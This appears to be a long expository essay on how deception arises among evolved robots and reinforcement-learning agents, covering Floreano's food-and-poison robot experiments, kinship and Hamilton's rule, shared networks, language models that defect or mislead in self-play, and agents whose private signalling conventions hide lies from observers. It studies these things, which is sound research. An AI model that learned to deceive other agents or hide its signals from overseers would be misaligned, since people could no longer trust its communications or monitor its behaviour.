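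Whenever relatedness exceeded c/b, which is Hamilton's rule rearranged, the robots evolved to share most of their food. When it was lower, they shared very little. When the two were equal, sharing stayed near its starting level of about half and varied a lot between populations, as expected if selection favored neither more nor less sharing. The rule held even though its usual derivation assumes that each mutation has a small effect. In one treatment, 40% of the test mutations changed a robot's foraging by more than a quarter.

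The robots could not recognize relatives or remember past encounters, so selection can favour helping kin without either ability. A separate study, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, had a similar result with pairs of robots. Those that always met a clone evolved to help, while those that met random partners helped less often than they would have by chance, which means they actively avoided helping. Neither experiment could produce lies because the robots had no way to signal.

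### Food, poison and a blue light

The laboratory that evolved Waibel's robots had already evolved robots that could signal. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square. Food lay near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, visible from anywhere, but the floor under each was a different colour, so a robot could tell them apart once it arrived. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds it spent at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. Each colony had ten one-minute trials.

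Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue lights without any direct penalty. A colony that used the lights to mark the food could help its members avoid the poison. But only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and robots sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

Each robot's neural network connected ten inputs directly to three outputs. Two outputs drove its tracks and the third switched its light. The robots' genomes fixed the strengths of all 30 connections, so the robots did not learn during their lives. Floreano and colleagues began with random genomes and bred 100 colonies for 500 generations, combining the genomes of successful robots and adding small mutations.

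The researchers varied relatedness and the *level of selection*, meaning whether individuals or whole groups are chosen to reproduce. A colony consisted of either ten clones or ten robots assigned to it at random. Under individual selection, the best 200 of the 1,000 robots became parents, whichever colony they came from. Under colony selection, every robot in the best 20 colonies became a parent, including any that had foraged badly. The researchers ran each of the four resulting treatments 20 times with working lights and 20 times with the lights disabled.

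| Colony members | Who reproduces | What the lights came to mean | Foraging with lights, compared with no lights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clones | Best colonies | Food in 12 runs, poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Food in some runs, poison in others | Better |
| Strangers | Best colonies | Food in some runs, poison in others | Better |
| Strangers | Best individuals | Misleading: robots lit up far from the food | Worse |

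*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, the doctoral thesis of one of the researchers (Mitri, 2009), reports that the lights improved foraging by 7.1% to 16.7% in three treatments. Among unrelated robots under individual selection, the lights made foraging 4.7% worse. In all 20 runs of that treatment, robots tended to shine their lights when they were far from the food.

The difference can be explained by whom deception harms. In a colony of clones, a genome that makes robots mislead their companions harms robots that carry the same genome. In a colony of unrelated robots under colony selection, a robot reproduces only if its colony does well, so misleading the others lowers its own chances. A robot can benefit from misleading its companions only when they are unrelated and selection acts on individuals, because it can then keep its place at the food and pass on its genome while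 they become less likely to pass on theirs.

Robots' signals were honest if the robots were clones or were under colony selection, but they signaled danger consistently only when both were true. In the runs where robots marked the poison, clones under colony selection lit up 82.3% of the time when they detected it, compared with 18.3% for clones under individual selection and 24.0% for unrelated robots under colony selection.

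### Why the robots kept following the light

In 17 of the 20 runs of the deceptive treatment, robots were still attracted to the blue light after 500 generations. They should have evolved to avoid it if it usually came from the wrong place.

Floreano and colleagues trace this attraction to blue light back to the start of evolution, when robots switched their lights on at random. Once some robots had evolved to find the food and stay there, more robots were near the food than anywhere else, so more blue light came from there. Approaching blue light therefore helped robots find food, even though no robot was signalling. In a separate experiment that supports this account, the researchers forced robots to switch their lights on at random throughout, and the robots evolved to approach blue light.

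Because the other robots followed blue light, a robot at the food did better if it stayed dark, and a robot elsewhere could reduce crowding at the food by lighting up, which is how the misleading signal could evolve. The robots' attraction to blue light fell significantly over the last 200 generations but had not disappeared by the end.

The robots began with no normal behaviour for others to misread, so at first no light could have misled them. They acquired one by accident, because a robot has to be near the food to feed and can't easily avoid being seen there. Animals' signals may start in the same way. Mitri's example is a bird whose clumsy movements when injured attract predators. If predators reliably attack birds that move like this, a healthy parent can pretend to be injured and lead them away from its young.

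It is less clear whether the robots deceived one another in the full sense. A robot that stays dark at the food is only hiding something, as Alice did when she concealed her goal. After a 2009 follow-up with the same robots, Mitri concluded that they were mainly concealing the food rather than deceiving. In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Floreano and Keller (2010) also claim only that altruistic communication never evolved in unrelated robots under individual selection. The safest reading is that selection among unrelated robots destroyed honest signalling and left signals that did the colony more harm than good.

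### Between clones and strangers

Floreano's colonies were either all clones or all strangers, and no primate group is like either. Mitri's thesis also reports an experiment that included intermediate levels of relatedness. Groups of eight robots evolved under individual selection with relatedness of 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 or 1, with 20 runs at each level. She measured how reliable the signals were by recording whether the blue light a robot saw came from a consistent direction relative to the food. The measure runs from 0, if the light gives no information about where the food is, to 1, if its direction is always predictable.

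Signals were more reliable among more closely related robots (a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match in order), and foraging was better too. Foraging stopped improving at a relatedness of 0.75, and clones did no better. To check that signals were responsible, Mitri evolved other robots that couldn't see blue light. Among these, the correlation between relatedness and foraging was only 0.17, just short of significance, so most of the effect on foraging seems to come from the signals.

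Robots at all five levels of relatedness switched on their lights about equally often. As relatedness rose, they did so more near the food and less near the poison or elsewhere. Counting signals would therefore not have distinguished honest groups from misleading ones. Anyone looking for deception among artificial agents could mistake frequent signals for cooperation.

*Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports a similar pattern in a selection experiment on bacteria, which release chemical signals to coordinate the production of useful enzymes. Bacteria that evolved at lower relatedness made less of the enzyme, and a gene involved in producing the signal was less active. According to signalling theory, such breakdowns happen because cheats exploit the signals of others. But a bacterium that signals less is not sending false information, so this result is better evidence that relatedness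 sustains communication than that strangers lie.

### From evolving robots to trained agents

Multi-agent training usually gives each agent either its own reward or a share of a team reward. Agents with separate rewards resemble unrelated animals under individual selection, because training reinforces an agent's actions regardless of what happens to its companions. A team reward resembles colony selection, because a useless agent receives as much as the one that did the work, just as poor foragers from good colonies get to reproduce. We would therefore expect agents with separate rewards to mislead one another when honesty would lower their own reward, and teammates to be honest with one another.

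The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Floreano's colonies never met and competed only through the researchers' choice of which to breed. In hide-and-seek, the two teams share an arena, and all the hiders gain if the seekers look in the wrong place. A team reward could therefore suppress deception among teammates while encouraging deception of the other team. It might also make some tricks easier, because an agent can act as a decoy and lose out individually if its team gains overall. The robot experiment gives no evidence on whether team rewards encourage deception between teams.

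Deception in that treatment also depended on scarcity. If all ten robots had fit around the food without pushing, a robot would have lost nothing by marking it, and selection would have done little to favour misleading lights. Separate rewards create a conflict of interest only if one agent's success gets in the way of another's. Two agents collecting apples in an orchard with plenty for both have separate rewards but no reason to lie about where the apples are.

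Artificial agents don't gain from one another's success just because they are similar. Natural selection favours helping relatives because they carry copies of the helper's genes, so helping them spreads those genes. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as a difference between replicators, such as genes, and the agents that carry them. Evolution changes how common each replicator is, while reinforcement learning changes one agent's behaviour based on its own reward. Two agents with identical networks have no incentive to help each other if each learns only from its own reward, so it isn't obvious that copies of one network count as clones.

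Designers can build kinship into the reward instead. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* notes that most multi-agent work treats agents as either full teammates or full opponents, and it tests relationships in between. Each of its 64 agents had a different genotype made of six genes, each with two variants. The agents played the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which a player can give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit. Each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both give than if both refuse. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus the other's payoff multiplied by the fraction of genes they shared.

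When rewards were weighted by similarity, agents learned to cooperate with those whose similarity to them exceeded c/b, as in Waibel's experiment. Without the weighting, every agent refused to cooperate. Under this reward, unlike in teams, one agent can cooperate with two others that treat each other as enemies. Similarly, a monkey can have a half-sister by her mother and a half-brother by her father who are unrelated to each other.

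However, Hamilton's relatedness measures how much more similar two agents are than average, not the fraction of genes they share. With two equally common variants of each gene, random agents share about half their genes, so this reward makes an agent value a stranger's payoff at about half its own. Under Hamilton's rule, the weight would be zero. Two agents that share four genes out of six get a weight of 0.67, but their relatedness is only about (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.33. Agents trained this way would be more generous to strangers than selection would make an animal, and probably more honest too. An experiment on deception should correct the weights by subtracting the average similarity. The prisoner's dilemma experiments had no signals, so they don't show how the weighting affects honesty.

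Team rewards also make it hard for an agent to tell whether its own actions earned the reward. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* that measuring each robot's contribution exactly means comparing every possible subset of the group, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the group's size. Designers who want to reward individual contributions therefore have to use rough estimates. Cazenille and colleagues warn that even a slight mismatch between an individual's interest and the group's can produce worse results for the group, and that robots may evolve poorer communication to gain an advantage over competitors. So a set-up meant to be cooperative may turn out closer to the deceptive treatment than its designers intended.

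### How related are primates?

If agents with separate rewards resemble strangers, whether having no relatives makes them more deceptive depends on how much a primate group differs from a group of strangers. An earlier robot experiment by Waibel and colleagues can't show how large that difference is. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) classifies the experiment as an abstract model of cooperative social animals in general rather than any particular species.

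*Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between bonobos and chimpanzees* found that male chimpanzees were not significantly more related to males in their own group than to males in neighbouring groups (p = 0.21), although male bonobos were (p < 0.01). The chimpanzee result weakens what should be a good case for the importance of kin, since male chimpanzees stay in the group where they were born. Females of both species usually move to another group. *Paternity and kin structure among neighbouring groups in wild bonobos at Wamba* found that female bonobos were no more related within groups than across them, and an earlier study had found the same in chimpanzees.

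Relatedness measures genetic similarity above the population average, so chimpanzees that are barely more similar to their own group than to neighbouring groups have an average relatedness only slightly above zero. The samples are small, and the paper on bonobos cites a study in the Taï forest in which male chimpanzees tended to be more related within groups than between them. Even so, a chimpanzee group seems much closer to Floreano's colonies of unrelated agents than to the colonies of clones. Removing the relatives from a group would not change its average relatedness much.

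A group's average relatedness is an incomplete guide to the behavior of animals that treat relatives differently. Waibel's robots couldn't recognize one another, so only the average mattered, but a monkey can be honest with her sister and deceive everyone else. *Postdispersal nepotism in male long‐tailed macaques* (Gerber, Krützen and colleagues, 2015) found that males that had left their birth group stayed longer in a new one if a half-brother or closer relative was there. *Avoidance of reproductive conflict and the evolution of menopause in chimpanzees* found that a female's relatedness to the males of her group rises as she gets older, presumably because her sons stay, while her relatedness to the other females remains low.

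Suppose a baboon in a troop of 40 has three close relatives and spends half its time with them. Kinship gives it a reason to be honest with those three, but it can deceive the other 36 as freely as an agent with no relatives could. Kinship may not restrain it much even among relatives. Mitri points out that relatives who live near one another also compete, and theoretical work suggests that this competition can cancel the advantage of helping relatives. For example, two brothers who want the same mate have less reason to be honest with each other than their relatedness suggests.

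Having no relatives probably makes agents with separate rewards more deceptive, but only slightly more than if they were as closely related as a primate troop. The large effect in Floreano's experiment is the difference between strangers and clones, so ants, which live in colonies of close kin, would be a better comparison for it than monkeys.

### Reasons to deceive one's family

Animals can also deceive their relatives. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that parents and offspring have conflicting interests even though they share half their genes. A mother is equally related to all her offspring, so selection favours her giving one infant more milk only if it gains more than a future sibling loses. The infant is fully related to itself but only half related to a full sibling, so extra milk is worthwhile for the infant until a full sibling loses twice what the infant gains, or a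 half-sibling loses four times as much. Between the mother's limit and the infant's, the infant benefits from seeming hungrier than it is. Trivers expected infants to use such psychological tactics because they are too weak to take what they want by force.

The same reasoning applies to the young monkey whose scream brings his mother running. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she loses 2 units by rescuing him, and that he gains 10 if he is really under attack and 3 if he only wants the food. With relatedness of 0.5, she should come for a real attack, since 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, but not for the food, since 0.5 × 3 − 2 = −0.5. The son's net gain from screaming for food, counting her loss, is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. If she can't tell the screams apart, she does best to come every time as long as more than one in seven is real. He can therefore deceive her quite often before she does better by ignoring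 him.

The son's false scream works only if his relatedness to his mother is between 0.2 and about 0.67, a range that includes their actual relatedness of 0.5. Below that range, she wouldn't come even for a real attack, so he would have no reason to scream. Above it, she would be willing to help him get the food anyway, so he would have no reason to pretend.

Mitri found no such peak in the middle. Her robots' signals became steadily more reliable as relatedness rose. But her robots approached the blue light because it helped them find food for themselves, whereas a monkey's mother responds to a scream because it is a sign that her son needs help. Some animals do use signals as the robots did. Mitri cites observations of great tits and tufted capuchin monkeys giving false alarm calls that scare companions away from food, and this deception doesn't depend on the victims being relatives.

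Agents are usually trained with separate rewards, which give a companion's success a weight of 0, or with a team reward, which gives it a weight of 1, the same as the agent's own. An agent with a weight of 0 has no reason to give up reward to rescue a companion, and one with a weight of 1 would help its companion get food without being tricked. The lack of relatives therefore suppresses false screams, though it may slightly increase deception of the kind seen between strangers. To find false screams, researchers would have to train one agent that can call for help and another that can give up reward to help it, using weights between 0 and 1, and see whether false calls appear at intermediate weights and disappear as the weight nears 0 or 1.

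## What happens to deception when all the agents share one network?

If researchers trained one agent to call for help and another to come running, the two would probably use the same neural network. In *parameter sharing*, one set of network weights (the adjustable numbers that training changes) serves all the agents. Each agent still has its own observations and chooses its own actions, so two copies of the network can do different things at the same moment. But anything one agent learns changes all the others too, as if every monkey in a troop had the same brain.

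One might expect sharing a network to suppress deception, since an agent would seem to have nothing to gain by deceiving a copy of itself. Robots in colonies of clones evolved honest signals, and agents that share a network are even more alike than clones because they also share everything they learn.

The argument fails for the most common kind of training with individual rewards. Sharing a network may still make deception harder to sustain for a different reason, but there is little evidence on this.

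### One network, several roles

Researchers share networks mainly to speed up learning. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) explains that every agent's experience can then train the same network. Each game with six soldiers provides six soldiers' worth of experience.

One drawback of sharing a network is that it responds the same way whenever its input is the same. Suppose a lumberjack and a spy have exactly the same view of a tree. The lumberjack should harvest it and the spy should look for the general, but a network that receives only the view can't tell them apart. It could choose at random, but the odds would be the same for both.

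The usual remedy is to add a label to each agent's observations. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this *agent indication* and prove that it lets one policy reproduce any collection of separate policies, including the best ones. If no two agents can ever receive the same observation, each observation reveals which agent is acting, so a single policy can do whatever that agent's own policy would have done. Labels make this true of any game without changing anything else about it, because (view, lumberjack) and (view, spy) are different inputs.

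The proof also covers dishonest policies. With labels, a single network can lie when it plays the spy and tell the truth when it plays the lumberjack. Sharing a network therefore doesn't rule out any kind of deception in principle. But the proof concerns what a policy can represent, and some combinations may be hard for a network of limited size to learn.

Both of the main experiments discussed so far use something like a label. In hide-and-seek, each agent observes which team it is on. In Rescue the General, the network has a common body and separate output sections for red, green and blue. Training adjusts only the output section for the role the soldier is playing. This design let Aitchison and colleagues record what a soldier would have done in the same situation in another role.

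Terry and colleagues also point out that in competitive games, parameter sharing with labels is the same thing as the simplest form of self-play.

### Do copies of a network behave like clones?

We can test the comparison with clones on the prisoner's dilemma, where lying plays no part and the arithmetic is easy. Each of two players decides whether to pay 0.5 to give the other 1.5. An agent's payoffs are:

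| | Partner cooperates | Partner refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Agent refuses | 1.5 | 0 |

One network plays both agents and cooperates with probability *p*. They play once, and each copy makes its own random choice.

The standard way to train such a network is the *policy gradient*. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, write out the version for several agents. For a game with one move, the change to agent *j*'s weights is proportional to the average of

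A_j × ∇log π(a_j)

Here a_j is the action the agent took, and ∇log π(a_j) is the change to the weights that would make that action more likely. A_j is the agent's *advantage*, or how much more reward it got than expected. When the agents share a network, the algorithm pools these changes and applies them to one set of weights.

Suppose each copy cooperates with probability *p* = 0.5, so that each expects a payoff of 0.5. An agent that cooperates gets 1.0 or −0.5 equally often, an average of 0.25. An agent that refuses gets 1.5 or 0, an average of 0.75. Cooperating therefore yields 0.5 less than refusing. This holds for both copies, so pooling their experience changes nothing, and training makes the network less likely to cooperate. The difference is the same for every other value of *p*, because the partner's cooperation adds 1.5*p* on average whatever the agent does, while the agent's own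 cooperation always subtracts 0.5. The copies therefore learn to refuse each other.

Agents that share one network don't take advantage of being identical, because they choose independently even though they have the same probability of cooperating. In games where one copy happens to cooperate, the other is no more likely than usual to do so. Training credits each action only with the reward its own agent later receives, so it doesn't account for how making the network more cooperative would also make each agent's partner more cooperative.

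If the designers instead reward each agent with the sum of the two payoffs, the agents learn to cooperate. An agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 0.5 but raises its partner's by 1.5, so the reward each receives rises by 1.0.

Evolution in a colony of clones favors the same changes as training on the summed reward, even if each copy keeps its own payoff, because a mutation appears in every member at once. If a change to the weights raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 in both copies, each copy's payoff also rises from 0.5 to 0.6, again a rate of +1.0. If the change affected only one copy, its payoff would fall to 0.45 and its partner's would rise to 0.65. Training with individual rewards in effect estimates the result of changing one copy and then changes both, so it can leave both worse off.

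| How the weights change | Effect of cooperating that counts | Pull on cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient, individual rewards | Agent's own cost | −0.5 |
| Policy gradient, summed reward | Own cost and partner's benefit | −0.5 + 1.5 = +1.0 |
| One change tried in all copies at once | Own cost and benefit from an equally changed partner | −0.5 + 1.5 = +1.0 |

These numbers were calculated with the standard formula, not measured in an experiment. They match *rb* − *c* from Hamilton's rule, with relatedness (*r*) of 0 in the first row and 1 in the other two. Copies of a network that learn from individual rewards treat one another as unrelated individuals would.

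We can also see exactly what individual rewards leave out. Write r₁ and r₂ for the copies' payoffs. The gradient of their total payoff is the average of

(r₁ + r₂) × (∇log π(a₁) + ∇log π(a₂))

This multiplies out into four products, which share a factor of *p*(1 − *p*) that I leave out here. Two of them pair an agent's payoff with its own act and contribute −0.5 each. The other two pair an agent's payoff with its partner's act and contribute +1.5 each. The total is +2.0, or +1.0 for each copy. With individual rewards, the last two products drop out, and these are the ones that would make a copy behave like kin.

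The same steps apply to deception. In the false alarm example, the caller gains 3 units of fruit and the victim loses 4. With individual rewards, training reinforces the false alarm by +3, even though the victim has the same network. With a summed reward, the effect is 3 − 4 = −1, and the network learns not to give the false alarm. The signs would be the same if the agents had separate networks, so under a policy gradient the incentive to deceive depends on the reward and not on whether the agents share a network.

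Evolution favours honesty among clones only if they compete with other genomes. Floreano's robots lived in 100 colonies with different genomes, and the honest colonies left more descendants than the others. When one network plays every agent in the only population, no agent is more similar to its companions than average, so relatedness is undefined. A designer who tries altered versions of the weights and keeps the best restores the competition, so the table lists that method alongside the summed reward.

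### Language models that defect against themselves

Piche and colleagues trained several language models by self-play, and their results fit the calculation. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers removed its name and called the moves A and B so that the models couldn't recognize it from their training data. In the other two games, two players divided items or coins that they valued differently. The models tended to cooperate at first, but when each player learned from its own reward, average rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three games.

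The games lasted several rounds, so the models could have learned to cooperate by punishing refusals. The calculation for a single round leaves out this possibility. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) explains that stable cooperation is possible when the game repeats indefinitely, but that self-interested learners rarely find it.

An agent can play greedily without deceiving. In the coin game, each player privately learns how much the coins are worth to it, and the players exchange messages before making their claims. An agent could lie about its value to get a larger share, but it could also report the value truthfully and claim all the coins anyway. Low average rewards show that identical agents failed to act like kin, but finding out whether they lied would require checking the messages separately.

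Piche and colleagues also trained models with a method that restores part of what individual rewards leave out, by adding *k* times the partner's advantage to the agent's own. *k* grows when the agent has recently done better than expected and becomes negative when it has done worse. In the single-round calculation, the pull on cooperation would be −0.5 + 1.5*k*, which is positive once *k* exceeds one third. So *k* acts like a relatedness that changes with the agent's recent performance. Models trained this way earned more in total and were hard for greedy opponents to exploit.

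### Learning both sides of a lie

Sharing a network may affect how well deception works, even if it leaves the motive unchanged, because the agents learning to deceive and the agents they try to deceive use the same network.

When a monkey invents a trick, only her own brain changes, and her companions must discover the trick for themselves, usually by being fooled. When one network plays every role, whatever it learns about a disguise while playing the deceiver is also available when it plays the victim. For example, once a red soldier has learned to walk up to trees and harvest nothing, the shared layers of the network have probably come to represent that pattern, and the output section for blue uses the same layers. Detection may therefore improve alongside deception more than it could in a monkey troop.

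The deception bonus in Rescue the General suggests a more precise version of this argument, because against observers who know exactly how each role acts in its situation, red can at best hide its role. A blue soldier whose own network also plays red is closer to such an observer than a monkey watching a companion is, because its weights already contain information about how reds behave. This should push agents from misleading one another towards merely hiding things. But the output section for blue doesn't automatically use the section for red, and blue often can't see what red sees, so blue may still be unable to tell whether a particular soldier is lying.

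When agents share a network without labels, one agent also can't be the only habitual liar. Suppose monkeys flee from alarm calls as long as at least half of the calls are real. In a troop of 20, one habitual liar can do well because the other 19 are honest, so the monkeys keep fleeing. If one unlabelled network controls all 20, a habit of lying spreads to the whole troop, and alarms soon stop working. The network could instead lie only occasionally, but individual rewards would push every copy to lie more as long as lying increased the liar's reward. With labels, the network can have just one monkey lie, though training won't necessarily favour this.

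On the other hand, pooling experience makes tricks easier to find. If one copy happens to tell a useful lie, all of them become more likely to tell it, whereas a monkey's discovery may be lost when she dies. Pooling therefore helps if deception is hard to learn, which is one explanation for why red soldiers without the bonus never learned it. But only one of the six soldiers is red, so most of the experience that shaped the shared part of the network came from soldiers with no reason to impersonate anyone.

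A network can treat others differently from itself even when it uses the same weights to process both. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) gave three language models a scenario in which a burglar asks which room holds an expensive object that the model also wants to steal. The models sent him to the room with the cheap object in 73.6%, 100% and 100% of cases, although each model used the same weights to process its own goals and the burglar's.

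Carauleanu and colleagues then trained the models so that their internal activity when recommending a room to the burglar resembled their activity when recommending one to themselves. The rates of deceptive answers fell to 17.3%, 9.4% and 2.7%. The models could still mostly work out that the burglar's beliefs might differ from their own, so they hadn't simply stopped distinguishing themselves from the burglar. However, the smallest model still deceived almost every time in a new story about a treasure hunt, so it may have learned little beyond the original scenario. Similar representations of oneself and others seem to reduce deception, but sharing weights doesn't guarantee that the representations will be similar. Labels tend to make them less similar, since they are there to help the network tell agents apart.

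Any skill the network gains at detecting deception may also be narrow. In his review, Chelărescu argues that an agent trained by self-play would learn to withstand deception only if self-play could reproduce that deception exactly. A monkey that joins a new troop meets companions with different histories and tricks. Agents that have met only copies of themselves might be easy for others to deceive, even if they are hard for one another to fool.

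### Private conventions

If researchers find little deception among agents that share one network, detection may have kept pace with lying, or the agents may be deceiving one another in ways the researchers can't recognize.

Agents trained only with copies of themselves can settle on conventions that nobody else understands. Chelărescu cites work showing that self-play can produce highly idiosyncratic policies, which coordinate perfectly with their own copies but badly with new partners. For example, two hiders might learn that pushing a box twice means the seeker has gone, while an observer would think the pushes were clumsy.

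Field workers know what a scream normally means from years of watching monkeys. With artificial agents, it is hard to identify the normal meaning that a deceptive act exploits, because that meaning may change from one training run to the next. Some colonies of Floreano's robots honestly used blue light to mark poison, and anyone who assumed that it meant food would have mistaken them for deceptive colonies. It is just as easy to miss deception. If pushing a box twice means that the seeker has gone, an agent that does it while the seeker is still there is lying, but an observer who doesn't know the code sees nothing wrong.

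Researchers could separate these cases by *cross-play*, pairing agents from different training runs. If a signal misleads agents from other runs but not the sender's own copies, those agents probably don't know the convention. If it also misleads the copies, and the sender gains from it, that is much better evidence of deception. Comparing each signal with what the sender could see at the time would also help, because it can show what the signal usually means without anyone having to guess in advance.

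A private convention is less useful for deceiving rivals that share the same network. Blue soldiers might develop a passphrase of movements to recognize one another, but the same network plays red, so red has the passphrase in its weights too, and training would reward it for using the passphrase as a disguise. With separate networks, red would have to learn the passphrase by watching blue. Sharing a network could therefore make honest signals harder to protect, even as it helps agents detect lies.

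### What happened when researchers used separate networks

To test the effect of sharing directly, researchers can train the same agents with separate networks and compare the results. Two of the experiments already described include such a comparison, called an *ablation*, but neither was designed to measure how sharing changes deception.

Baker and colleagues also trained hide-and-seek agents with separate networks. These agents went through the same stages but needed more training, so the arms race doesn't depend on sharing. This suggests that sharing wasn't the reason deception was absent from the game. But hiders have little need to mislead anyone once they can lock themselves in a shelter, so the comparison doesn't show how sharing affects deception when deception is useful.

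Aitchison and colleagues also tried giving each role its own model in Rescue the General. Red then no longer shared a network with blue, though the four blue soldiers presumably still shared one. They report that this made little difference to the results and that training took longer.

This is the better test of whether detection keeps pace with lying, because it separates the deceiver from those it deceives. If sharing a network had greatly helped blue see through red's disguise, blue should have done noticeably worse without it, so the result is evidence against a large effect. The evidence is weak because Aitchison and colleagues mention the comparison in a single sentence and don't say whether they compared scores, blue's guesses about roles, or both. Red's deception was also weak in the main experiment, and absent unless red received the bonus, so any difference would probably have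 been small.

No study published between 2024 and 2026 seems to have measured deception with and without a shared network, but some show that agents sharing one can learn to deceive. *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a system for training language-model agents, includes experiments with Werewolf, a party game much like Mafia. All the agents in training used one model, and during training they developed tactics that included misdirection, such as urging the other players to keep an eye on the seer and the witch. This shows that sharing a network doesn't prevent deception, but not whether it makes deception more or less common, because there was no comparison with separate models. The game is also built around lying, and the model had presumably read about lying before training began.

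*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) shows that agents can easily share a network and still have opposed interests. One language model plays both an attacker and a defender. To improve the attacker, the algorithm holds the defender's copy fixed and reinforces whatever helps the attacker against it. The algorithm never counts harm to the defender against the attacker's moves, even though both are the same model. The same omission makes copies behave like strangers in the prisoner's dilemma.

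A proper test would use a game in which agents compete individually and can gain by misleading one another, such as the robots' game with food, poison and a blue light. Researchers could train four groups, one for each combination of shared or separate networks and individual or summed rewards, and then measure how reliably the light indicates food. If the calculation is right, summed rewards should produce honest signals and individual rewards misleading ones, whether or not the agents share a network. Sharing would then mainly affect how long the misleading signals keep working. If agents with individual rewards were honest when they shared a network but not when they had separate ones, kinship could not explain the difference. The most likely explanation would be that the shared network had learned to recognize its own lies.

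## Does it matter that the training algorithm can see what every agent sees?

A monkey can learn only from what she sees, hears and feels. The algorithm that trains a group of artificial agents usually has access to much more information, including the private observations of the agents that a liar is trying to fool. This seems to give a liar in training a big advantage, because the algorithm can detect whether the victim saw through the lie.

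In the most common set-up, the algorithm's extra information mostly stops being an advantage, because it only affects how the algorithm scores an agent's actions. An agent that can't observe the information itself learns from the average score across the situations it can't tell apart. But an algorithm that scores actions using only the current state of the environment can teach agents to lie at the wrong times. Researchers also give deceivers help that no primate has when they train agents on one another's actual beliefs.

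### How a critic trains a policy

To use the policy gradient, the algorithm has to estimate each action's advantage. One way to measure what an action brought is to wait until the game ends and add up every reward the agent received after it. This total, the *full return*, is noisy because it also reflects everything else that happened in the game. With a critic, the algorithm can judge the action immediately:

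advantage ≈ reward now + critic's estimate afterwards − critic's estimate before

Suppose a hider locks a box during the preparation phase of hide-and-seek, when nobody scores. If the critic's estimate of the hider's future reward rises from 20 to 35, the advantage is 0 + 35 − 20 = 15, and training makes locking the box more likely. The algorithm updates the critic at the same time, moving its earlier estimate towards the reward received plus the later estimate.

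A *decentralized critic* receives one agent's *history*, which is everything that agent has observed and done so far in the game. A *centralized critic* may receive all the agents' histories, the current state of the environment (as in hide-and-seek), or both. Amato explains that researchers can give the critic any information during training, because agents don't need the critic to play. A red soldier in Rescue the General would still have to guess what a blue soldier can see, even if its critic had received blue's view in every training game.

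### Why the extra information averages out

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves that a critic with all the agents' histories and a critic with only one agent's history give that agent's policy the same update on average. The proof assumes both critics have trained long enough to be accurate. The decentralized critic's estimate is then the average of the centralized critic's estimates over everything the agent doesn't know. The agent can't base its actions on things it doesn't know, so the updates from the centralized estimates average out to the update from the decentralized one.

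The proof covers agents that share one reward. But its averaging step doesn't require a shared reward, so the result should also hold for rivals if each has a critic that estimates its own reward.

Suppose an agent can lie to a victim about where some fruit is, but can't tell whether the victim has seen the fruit. The lie earns +1 if the victim hasn't seen it, which has probability 0.7, and −1 if the victim has. Staying silent earns 0.

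A centralized critic, which has every agent's history, gives a lie +1 if the victim saw nothing and −1 otherwise. A decentralized critic gives every lie the average of these scores, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The agent learns to lie with either critic because the average score is the same. The *variance* of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean, is 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.4² = 0.84 with the centralized critic and 0 with the decentralized one.

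Lyu and colleagues use a similar example, in which an agent wins or loses the same amount depending on whether its action matches something that only the other agent observed. They prove that updates made with a centralized critic are at least as variable as those made with an accurate decentralized critic, and can be more variable.

This extra noise matters most when the algorithm learns from few examples. In a batch of ten lies, there is a 5% chance that most of them fail, in which case the centralized critic's scores would discourage lying. That would almost never happen in a batch of thousands.

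The centralized critic therefore gives this liar no advantage over a monkey who tries the same lie. The monkey would also gain fruit about 70% of the time and get into trouble about 30% of the time, so she'd learn from the same mixture of +1s and −1s. This applies to victims too. An agent that can't tell false alarm calls from real ones learns only how much fleeing is worth on average, even if the algorithm has the information that a particular call is false.

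### Noise and joint tricks

Lyu and colleagues also show that a centralized critic can't by itself teach two agents to coordinate. In the *Climb Game*, two agents each pick one of three actions. If both pick the first, they earn 11, but if one picks the first and the other the second, they lose 30. The third action never loses anything. When the agents choose at random, the first action earns one of them an average of (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3, and the third earns the same agent (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 ≈ 3.7. A centralized critic's estimates include the 11, but each agent's update still averages over its partner's actions, so both agents drift to the third action and earn 5. Experiments confirmed this for both kinds of critic, but a single controller that chose both actions always found the 11. A deception that needs two agents and goes badly wrong if only one tries it would be hard to learn for the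 same reason.

In practice critics make errors, and centralized critics tend to be more accurate. A decentralized critic has to learn the average of outcomes that vary for reasons it cannot observe, and that average shifts whenever the other agents change their behaviour. Lyu and colleagues expect a decentralized critic to give less accurate estimates but steadier updates. They found that the two performed about equally well in most of the games they tried, including predator and prey and several battles from the video game StarCraft.

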